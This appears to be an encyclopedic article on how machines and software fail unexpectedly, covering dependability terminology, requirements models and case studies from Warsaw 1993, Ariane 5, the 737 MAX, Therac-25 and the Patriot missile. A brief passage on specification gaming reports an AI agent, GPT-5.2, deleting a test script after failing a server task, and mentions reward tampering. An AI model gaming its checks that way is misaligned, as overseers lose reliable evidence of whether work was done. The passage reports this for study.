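# Unexpected failures of machines and software

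## What counts as a failure, and against which specification?

An unexpected failure of a machine or a computer program is an event in which it stops giving people what they need, in a way its makers did not foresee. The cause may be a coding error or a damaged chip, but a system can also do harm while every part works as specified, because the specification left out something that mattered. Programs that search automatically for high scores can also find ways to score well without doing the job. Engineers have studied such events for decades under the headings of reliability, safety and dependability, and researchers in artificial intelligence have their own names for this last problem. These fields share many terms, but they do not always mean the same things by them, especially by "failure".

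### From fault to failure

On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps around New Zealand stopped taking cards. The Waikato Herald reported that the payment machines were down for more than ten hours. According to the Gisborne Herald, company spokesmen said that nobody had programmed the new payment system, introduced the year before, for the leap year. In RNZ's *Finding issue behind petrol station leap day glitch took some 'head scratching'* (2024), a manager at Invenco, which supplies the payment software, said staff puzzled over the problem before they found and corrected the code responsible.

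Engineers describe an event like this as a chain. The *fault* is the cause, here the code that could not handle the date. The fault produces an *error*, a wrong state inside the system, perhaps a date that the terminal treated as invalid. The *failure* is the departure from correct service that the motorist experiences, here a card that does not work. These definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to record a minimum consensus on vocabulary after more than twenty years of discussion among specialists.

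The faulty code was in the pumps for at least two months without producing an error. A fault that is not producing errors is *dormant*. It becomes *active* when some input or circumstance makes it produce one, and in the pumps the trigger was the date. An active fault does not always lead to a failure. The program may overwrite the wrong value before anything uses it, or a spare component may supply the right one. If the terminal had used the date only to label a log file that nobody opened, motorists could still have bought fuel.

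The chain also runs from one system into the next. For the filling station, the terminal's failure to take a card is a fault in something it depends on, and the station in turn fails its customers. Where an investigator stops tracing the chain back is partly a matter of judgement. The fault in New Zealand could be the line of code or the lack of a test that would have caught it. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by defining a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

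All this depends on the meaning of "correct service", and their definition has two parts. A service fails if it does not comply with its functional specification. It also fails if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If Invenco's specification required the terminals to work on every calendar date, the code violated it. If the specification covered only ordinary years, the code might have complied, but the outage would still count as a failure because the terminals were installed to sell fuel and the specification did not fully cover that purpose.

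A definition with only the first part would be easier to apply, since a tester can compare behaviour with a document. With the second part, as Avižienis and colleagues concede, failures become "subjective and disputable", and people may recognise one only from its consequences. Many engineers use the word in other ways. Del Frate's thesis *Failure* (2014) separates notions of failure based on function, on specification and on material damage. It cites investigators who described the push-buttons of car seat belts as failed but still functioning. Both can be true, because a part can fail in one of these senses and not in another.

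### The argument behind a specification

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software requirements, worked from the early 1990s on how to tell whether a specification describes the function adequately before the consequences arrive. They published a condensed version of this work with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave calls the environment "the only thing" for requirements. People want a machine to make something true in the world around it, not just to produce a certain pattern of signals.

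The model therefore keeps three kinds of statement apart. The *requirement*, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. The *specification*, S, describes what the system itself must do, in terms of events that the system and its surroundings share, such as a coin dropping or a barrier unlocking. The *domain assumptions*, W, are beliefs about the world that hold whatever the system does. The designer's task is to make sure that

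W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. A second condition covers the inside of the machine. If P is the program and M the hardware it runs on, then M, P ⊢ S: the program, on that hardware, must behave as the specification demands.

*A reference model for requirements engineering*, from a course by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives a small example, using D for W. A city wants to charge one dollar for entry to a park. R has two clauses: no one may enter without paying, and anyone who has paid may enter. The city chooses a coin-operated turnstile in a fence. S is the single rule that the barrier must be unlocked whenever visitors have inserted more coins than the barrier has made turns. W includes the assumptions that nobody can climb over the fence or dig under it, that the power is always on, and that the coin slot never fills up.

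Taken literally, that rule is too weak. It specifies when the barrier must be unlocked but not when it must be locked, so a turnstile with no lock would satisfy it and let everyone in free. The lecturers surely meant "when, and only when", and any human engineer would read it that way, which is how gaps of this kind survive review.

With the rule repaired, the argument can still fail in four other places. One is the program, which may depart from S. Suppose it keeps its two counts in 16-bit variables, which hold numbers up to 65,535 and then wrap round to zero. Daniels and Tudor (2022) use this defect as an example in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The first 65,535 visitors each pay and walk in. The next coin sets the coin count to zero, which is not greater than the 65,535 entries, so the barrier stays locked. No later coin can unlock it, because the coin count can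 never go above 65,535.

The hardware may also fail to do what the program specifies. A cosmic ray can flip one bit of a stored count, so that a correct program then works from a wrong number.

When W is false, the requirement can fail even though the machine meets its specification, as when someone uses a ladder to get over the fence beside the turnstile or digs under it. The proof that W and S together give R is still valid, but one of its premises is untrue. This happened with the braking logic of an airliner at Warsaw in 1993. Designers should therefore be wary of long lists of assumptions, because each one makes the proof easier but adds another premise that could be false. Godfrey and colleagues advise considering how likely each assumption is to be false and how serious the consequences would be, then deciding whether the system should detect the case and react.

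The last break is in R, the park requirement, because both of its clauses concern entry. The lecturers also assume that the barrier is the only way in or out of the park, so a barrier that turned inwards but never outwards would meet R in full and trap every paying visitor. Checking the proof more carefully would not reveal this problem, because the proof is sound and the omission is in the requirement.

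These breaks fit the two-part definition fairly well. A wrong program or a broken chip violates the specification. A weak S or an incomplete R means the specification never described the function adequately. A false assumption is harder to classify. Avižienis and colleagues list "unwarranted assumptions" among specification faults, but they also count a power supply disturbance as a fault from outside the system, so two careful investigators could classify the same power cut differently.

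### Can software fail?

Some safety engineers object to the phrase "software failure" because programs do not wear out as physical parts do. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, holds that software does not fail unless the computer running it does. On this view, software contributes to accidents by doing what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. Leveson adds that most software-related losses come from errors in requirements, either wrong or incomplete assumptions about the controlled system or conditions that the software does not handle. The word "most" deserves some caution because the works cited for it date from 1992 and 2012.

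The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Software Never Fails* shows why this usage is helpful. It defines a failure as an event in which a working component breaks, whereas a design error is present from the start. Consider a database whose components together give it a 20 per cent chance of failing in a year. An engineer who thinks only about failures adds a second copy and calculates a 4 per cent chance that both will fail (0.2 × 0.2). But the same bad commands may fill both disks. Worse, the copies may lose contact, both act as the main one, and accept conflicting changes. No component has broken in that last case, so a search for broken parts will miss it.

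The philosophers Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *On malfunctioning software*. A screwdriver can be worse than others of the same model, but copies of a program cannot differ in this way unless the hardware differs. If a programmer means to multiply x by y and writes x + y by mistake, every copy adds correctly, and the mistake is the designer's. Floridi and colleagues do allow that a whole type of software can "misfunction" in a limited sense, when it has a harmful side effect that a comparable program avoids.

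The term "design error" hides a difference between two kinds of failure. The program that adds has departed from its specification, while the program in Leveson's typical case follows a bad one. The remedy for the first is to check the code, and for the second to question the requirement. In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) object that the position wrongly presupposes that a program is a self-contained thing through which an engineer has complete control of a machine. No technique can reliably find every fault in modern software, and many people besides the engineer shape how a program is built and run. Its performance can therefore vary even when neither a hardware failure nor a design error is the cause.

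Statisticians of software have a more practical complaint. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering at City University London, made it in a message to a system safety mailing list, reproduced in Jensen (2015), *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Littlewood grants that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur exactly, but it is uncertain when they will recur. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) expresses the same idea as a formula: the nth output is Aₙ = F(Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, E₁), where F is a fixed function and the inputs E arrive at random. Failures therefore also occur at random times, so the software can be given a failure rate, which people need when they decide whether a protection system is good enough. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that this approach has been used successfully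 to assess software that protects nuclear power plants in the United Kingdom.

Daniels and Tudor think the number is often worthless, and their best example is again a leap day. A program that mishandles 29 February starts work on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and the next day it fails. If the failure rate is a constant λ, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so it takes about 4.6/λ hours without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that the rate is below λ. The program's 35,040 hours therefore support a claim of at most one failure in about 7,600 hours, or roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of failing in the next 24, when it was in fact certain to fail. Running a thousand copies side by side would not have helped, because they would all have reached 29 February together.

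Littlewood writes that the simple models hold only where the user can justify their assumptions, and a fault tied to the calendar plainly violates those assumptions. Littlewood also accepts that nobody will be able to demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, a figure often quoted for aircraft. Jensen, who works on military systems, doubts even the general approach, because failures in combat depend on one another and on an opponent. The standards also differ, with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommending statistical testing of software, while engineers working to the aviation standard DO-178C are not allowed to convert a software level into a failure rate.

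Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both faults and failures. A fault is in the program from the start, as Leveson's side insists, while a failure is an event whose timing can be uncertain, as Littlewood insists. An engineer who uses separate words for the two can look for accidents in which no part breaks and still ask how often a system will fail to do what its users need.

### Never imagined, or imagined and dismissed

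A failure that surprises users may be one the designers foresaw. Godfrey and colleagues also discuss a traffic light. The requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide, the specification forbids green in both directions at once, and the assumptions are that drivers obey the law and cars work. The lecturers also assume that the power stays on, because they judge power failures in their part of the world rare enough to ignore. Where cuts are common, they suggest a back-up battery that flashes red in every direction, so that drivers treat the junction as an all-way stop. If the lights in their own town go dark and two cars collide, the failure will surprise the drivers, but the designers considered it and decided not to guard against it.

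Designers make other assumptions without deciding to. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine an AI system that directs traffic, whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs. They write that such assumptions are more likely to be details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

Avižienis and colleagues draw a related distinction between mistakes, which people make without being aware of them, and bad decisions, which people make on purpose but without malice, usually to save money or preserve performance. They add that people often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after a failure. So a dismissed danger can surprise even the person who dismissed it, because they knew of the event but misjudged where it would lead. A dismissed danger can, however, leave a record, which someone can review when the system moves to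 a town with a worse electricity supply. Dangers that nobody imagined are not on any list, so engineers need some method of searching for them. The New Zealand pumps are hard to place in either category, because every programmer knows that leap years exist, but presumably nobody connected that knowledge with that piece of code.

### When a search finds the gap

An *optimiser* is a process, such as evolution or reinforcement learning (training by reward), that searches many candidates for the one that scores best. An optimiser searching for the cheapest device that satisfies the unrepaired turnstile rule will select the gate with no lock. Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded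 it for the height of the red block's underside, but the robot turned the red block upside down instead. *Reward hacking*, in the narrower sense, is specification gaming in which the score is the reward used in training.

Many authors treat "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as synonyms. Krakovna and colleagues use a separate term, reward tampering, for interference with the objective itself, such as overwriting the stored reward. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of AI agents, applies "specification gaming" to a case close to reward tampering, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to configure a server and then deleted the test script. The narrower sense of reward hacking is worth keeping because reward hacking may cause specification gaming, and asking whether it does makes no sense if the terms are synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*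 (2026) measures gaming in models that have finished training, but could not determine how much of it carries over from exploits that training had rewarded.

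## How can a machine do what it was told and still cause an accident?

A gap between a machine's specification and what is required of it can do harm even when no optimiser is searching for the gap. A wet runway or a faster rocket may be enough to make an assumption about the machine's operating conditions false, and the machine then causes an accident by following its specification.

### Warsaw, 1993

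On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. A passenger and one of the two pilots died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft had been serviceable, but two of the systems that slow it down after landing had started about nine seconds late.

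One of these systems is the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. The other is the thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air. A reverser that opened in flight brought down a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991 and killed 223 people. The A320's designers therefore locked both systems until sensors in the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. In the terms of the reference model, the argument for the design ran roughly like this:

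- **Requirement (R):** the crew can use spoilers and reversers as soon as the aircraft has landed, and never in flight.
- **Specification (S):** when the crew selects the spoilers, they extend if both main landing-gear legs carry enough weight to compress their shock absorbers (at least 6,300 kg each), or if the wheels on both legs are turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots. The reversers open only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
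- **Domain assumption (W):** an aircraft meets these conditions whenever it has landed, and only then.

The trouble at Warsaw was with "whenever", not "only then". The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against an expected crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left landing gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

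Clive Leyman, a visiting professor of mechanical engineering at City University with past connections to Airbus, later analysed the light landing in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that at 152 knots the wings were still holding up 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed just under 59. That left about 7 tonnes on the wheels, but the two shock absorbers needed 12.6 between them. Even with the wings level, the crew would have waited about four seconds for the aircraft to slow down enough. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but they stayed locked because the wings were carrying too much of the weight.

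The alternative condition for the spoilers, wheel speed, was not met either. The left wheels were in the air for part of the time. Leyman argues that the right ones were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, with too little weight on them to spin up. The wheel brakes had a separate rule that also depended on wheel speed. The pilot tried the brakes after the first touch, found they did not work, and asked the other pilot to help. Once the left leg registered contact, the spoilers and reversers came on, and the brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

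All three systems had worked as specified, and the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. Even so, the Main Commission attributed the accident to "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" after the windshear warning. The crew had switched off their weather radar. They did not react when a cockpit display showed a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and they did not abandon the landing while they still could. The investigators treated the braking logic as a factor in the crew's actions, along with a manual that had too little information about how much runway a fast landing needs. They also described a weather front crossing the airfield, wind data that reached the tower late, standing water on the runway and three badly worn tyres.

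Leyman estimated the effect of each factor on the stopping distance. A rule that needed only one main leg and the nose wheel, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, would by itself have stopped the aircraft after 2,745 metres, just inside the 2,830 available. Landing at the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual would have stopped it in about 2,225 metres, and landing without aquaplaning in about 2,350. Some of the inputs are Leyman's own guesses, so the 85-metre margin for the different rule is not very reliable. If each of these changes would have prevented the overrun, there is little point in arguing about which one was the cause, and Leyman declined to choose.

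Leyman's analysis also shows how fragile the domain assumption was. The logic would work at approach speeds up to 23 knots above normal. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add 20 knots for windshear, which left 3 to spare, while Airbus's own manual allowed 15 and left 8. So the safety of the braking logic depended partly on a number in an operating manual, which an airline could change without touching the aircraft. (On the day, the aircraft crossed the start of the runway 29 knots above normal, outside both limits.)

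Kang's *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* describes how to reason about such a case. If the environment changes from W to W′, the old specification, S, may no longer deliver the requirement, R. Engineers then need a new specification, S′, that delivers R in the changed environment (W′, S′ ⊢ R). Leyman had heard informally that Airbus did something like this by adding logic that removes part of the lift as soon as the wheels touch the ground. By the same account, Lufthansa advised pilots to use less flap in extreme weather, which keeps S and tries to restore W. This is cheaper, but it works only if pilots follow the advice.

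### Ariane 5, 1996

At Warsaw, the weather changed the conditions in which the software operated. Engineers can also change those conditions by moving software to a different machine. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The official inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused the system's software from Ariane 4 with little change.

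One routine in that software aligned the system before launch. It had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement. During that time it converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value had always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the conversion overflowed.

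The programmers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, and because they judged that those variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That judgment was correct for Ariane 4. But the board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the surrounding documents were so bulky that the assumption was practically hidden from reviewers. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the unit, so an engineer who checked the software against its specification had nothing to compare the old assumption with.

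An overflow in a routine that nobody needed destroyed a rocket because the specification required the processor to shut down after any such error. That rule makes sense for random hardware faults, since a healthy back-up can take over. Here the back-up was running the same program on the same flight and had stopped a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The shutdown was not a coding fault, although one can argue about whether the unprotected conversion that caused the overflow was. The board noted that the supplier had only followed the specification it received.

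### The 737 MAX and Three Mile Island

One of the domain assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX was a prediction about how people would behave. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. All 189 people on board died. Another 157 died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, when the software again acted on a false reading.

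In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air accident, Indonesia's transport safety committee listed the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond among the contributing factors. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted movement and correct it within a few seconds, which industry guidelines allowed it to assume. It had tested this in a simulator, but according to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the tests reproduced only the movement that MCAS would cause and not the sensor fault behind it. In the real aircraft, a bad sensor also shook the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the Lion Air crew had to deal with several problems at once instead of the single one the test pilots had faced.

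MCAS responded to its input as Boeing had designed it to, so some engineers would not call this a software failure. But Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, includes the 737 MAX in a table of significant software failures. The table covers cases in which software or automation "did not behave as expected" and caused serious harm or a close call, whether or not the root cause lay in the software. This is close to the broad definition of failure that Avižienis and colleagues use.

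The same problem can occur without software. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened to release excess pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The President's Commission under John Kemeny explained later that year that the light showed only whether the valve's solenoid, the electromagnet that operates it, had power. The light went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, a sign that the valve was still open, but the operators were used to high readings there because of an existing leak. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument made the system appear too full, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

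The operators needed to know whether the valve was closed. The designers had given them a light that showed the command sent to the valve, on the assumption that the valve would move as commanded. That is a particularly poor assumption for an indicator, because it fails just when people most need the indicator. A sensor on the valve itself would have made the assumption unnecessary. Nothing in the braking logic at Warsaw broke, but the valve at Three Mile Island and the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft did. In those two accidents, though, a second device that was working properly turned an ordinary fault into a disaster, and testing that device against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

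### Evidence from spacecraft

Famous accidents cannot show how often requirements are to blame. Robyn Lutz, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, collected more systematic evidence in a 1993 paper on the errors that testers found late in the development of two planetary probes, during integration and system testing. Voyager had 87 errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, and Galileo had 122. A blog summary of the paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), describes how Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error behind it, and then to the flaw in the project's methods that had made the human error likely.

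Lutz sorted the program faults into four types. Behavioural faults, in which a function is present but does the wrong thing, made up 52 per cent of the total for Voyager and 47 per cent for Galileo. In an operating fault, a necessary operation is missing, often a check that incoming data are reasonable. A conditional fault is nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit. An interface fault is a wrong interaction with another part of the system.

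The great majority of interface faults came from poor communication between teams, typically between the software developers and the systems engineers. The other types of fault came mainly from developers not recognising or understanding a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing. Three years before the first flight of Ariane 5, Lutz recommended that requirements cover "defensive design", including overflow protection and behaviour under unexpected conditions.

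Lutz and Mikulski later summarised the 1993 result in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, writing that most of the critical problems found in testing involved requirements or interfaces. A review described in a NASA publication (2013) also traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors. In 2023 NASA attributed 40 per cent of 55 aerospace software failures to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations.

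These figures need careful interpretation. Programmers have presumably removed many simple coding errors by the time a spacecraft reaches system testing, so requirements errors would make up a larger share of those that remain anyway. The root cause is also a matter of judgement, and an analyst who keeps asking why will tend to settle on a cause further from the code.

The results from spacecraft in flight are more mixed. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski, also at the laboratory, examined 199 critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999. An anomaly was anything that surprised the operators, whether or not the software was at fault. The most common remedy was a change to documents or procedures (31 per cent), followed by changes to software on the ground (23 per cent) and on the spacecraft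 (22 per cent). About a third of the anomalies arose in unusual circumstances, such as a hardware failure or a recovery from an earlier fault. Only 18 per cent occurred in critical phases such as launch or landing. All seven missions belonged to one laboratory, and three supplied 149 of the reports.

In 44 cases the engineers changed the software on the spacecraft. Lutz and Mikulski expected to find old requirements that had been wrong, but found hardly any. The engineers changed only the code in 15 cases, changed the design in 9, and added a requirement in 11. Seven of the new requirements dealt with rare events. A cloud of debris had blocked the view one spacecraft needed to work out its position, and on another the failure of two redundant units had overflowed a message queue. The other four compensated for hardware problems, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned.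 Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better work on the requirements before launch could have prevented most of these changes.

So the claim that most software trouble starts with requirements holds up better for these late tests than for flight, where code repairs outnumbered new requirements. The share depends on what counts as a requirements problem. In 41 of the 199 cases, the remedy was a new or updated procedure for the operators, and counting a missing procedure as a missing requirement makes the share much higher. Using a narrower definition on a slightly smaller set, Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, attributed 25 of 189 critical in-flight reports to newly discovered or misunderstood requirements. For tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, the figure was 65 out of 326.

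Some of those reports describe software that was working correctly. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes a tester who thought that a data channel gave the current value of a counter, when it gave the highest value the counter had reached. Operators made much the same mistake about the light at Three Mile Island. In another case, a tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it restarted, as its specification required. Project teams often close such reports without changing anything, since there is no defect to repair. Lutz and Mikulski recommend treating them as warnings, because behaviour that surprises a tester may later surprise an operator when more is at stake.

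### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. But a self-driving car can hurt someone even when nothing malfunctions, for instance when a camera that is working properly cannot pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

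The standard attributes such harm to a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the specification is incomplete or wrong for some situation, or that the equipment does not perform well enough in it. An insufficiency can go unnoticed for years, until a *triggering condition* such as glare, snow or an unusual road layout leads the vehicle to behave dangerously. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, so a company cannot simply assume that drivers will pay attention. In the reference model's terms, the triggering condition is often what makes a domain assumption false.

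ISO 21448 also divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That is hard to argue because nobody can list the unknown ones. Kang's reason for starting the search on the road and not inside the software is that engineers have to know which physical causes of error to expect before they can choose sensible tests. Researchers often test an image classifier by altering a few pixels, but in a real car something physical alters the pixels, such as snowfall or a knock to the camera.

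A gap of this kind appeared on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked the traffic. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, and its cars treat them as all-way stops, as Godfrey and colleagues wanted human drivers to do. But a car would sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm what it had detected before it moved. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that so many requests arrived together that some cars had to wait for an answer.

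By Waymo's own account, no car malfunctioned. The rule about asking for help suited occasional dark traffic lights, but it depended on the requests not all coming at once. The main harm was congestion, whereas ISO 21448 addresses injury. For the standard to apply, an engineer would have to show that the stationary cars put someone in danger, perhaps by delaying an ambulance. In response, Waymo started giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

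## Why do programming errors stay hidden and then do great damage?

Unlike the braking logic at Warsaw, which met its specification, the программs in other accidents violated theirs because of a coding error, even though they had passed their tests and perhaps run for years. Such an error stays hidden because it takes effect only under an unusual combination of timing, running time or input data that nobody tested. The damage then depends mostly on whether another check can stop the error from harming the people who rely on the program, and on how many copies of the program encounter the same conditions at once.

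### A race between operator and machine

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode.

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the treatment. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstruct what the software did. One of several tasks running at the same time read the mode, looked up the beam settings for it, and then spent about 8 seconds setting the magnets that steer the beam. It should have checked for corrections throughout,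 but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. A separate task, which positioned the turntable, did pick up the correction. An operator who finished editing within the 8 seconds could therefore leave the turntable set for electrons and the beam set for X-rays. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the software apparently had no check that the two settings matched.

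The error was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities finishes first. The doctors had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in under a second. The machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and showed a reading far below the requested dose. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The patient died five months later.

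AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into use, and on 11 April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the message, and they found that it appeared only when the typing was fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and the operator had been getting faster with practice. An engineer working slowly and carefully through a test was unlikely to trigger the fault.

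AECL's temporary remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch.

The Therac-25's software fault was also in an older model, the Therac-20, where it was only a nuisance. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing the data on the screen. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam when the settings were wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL had left most of that job to the software.

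### Counters that run out

The Therac-25 had a second, unrelated fault. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter each time. Another part of the program checked the position of the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

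In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, gave the "set" command at such a moment, while the turntable was still in a position meant only for lining up the patient. Leveson and Turner report that the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it found the cause. It corrected the error by setting the variable to a fixed value other than zero instead of adding to it.

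A much larger counter threatened the Boeing 787. Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had found a problem in laboratory testing, and the FAA issued an urgent directive in the Federal Register (2015). After 248 days of continuous power, a counter inside each generator control unit would overflow and the unit would go into a failsafe mode. The FAA did not give the counter's size or what it counted. However, the figure fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows when it reaches 2³¹:

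2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.6 days

The aircraft has four main control units, one for each engine-mounted generator, so that it still has electricity if one fails. If a crew had switched on all four at the same time, they would also stop at the same time, in any phase of flight. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The leap-day program that Daniels and Tudor describe has the same weakness.

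The counter overflows only after about eight months of continuous power, and airliners are rarely left on that long, which presumably explains why the fault had not appeared in service. A tester could see the overflow in seconds by starting the counter just below its limit instead of waiting eight months for it to count up from zero. The FAA told airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days until corrected software was ready, and estimated the cost at one hour's work, or $85 per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave airlines 12 months to install the new software, so restarting the aircraft was the official remedy for more than three years.

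### A rounding error that stopped cancelling

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, it also wounded 97 people, and the defending Patriot missiles were never launched. The Patriot battery had been running for over 100 hours.

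After a Patriot radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where it will be next and looks only in that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it off slightly short. The shortfall was 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.00000009537 seconds per tick. Over 100 hours it grows as follows:

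100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks

3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

This agrees exactly with *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office. The distances agree less well. The report gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which makes the error about 575 metres, but its table lists 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome, because the error grows in proportion to time and the system would already have lost its target after about 20 hours.

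The well-known calculation does not by itself explain the failure. Robert Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the software converts both times in the same way, nearly all the error disappears when it subtracts one from the other. The remaining error would have been about 0.0001 per cent of the interval, far too small to matter.

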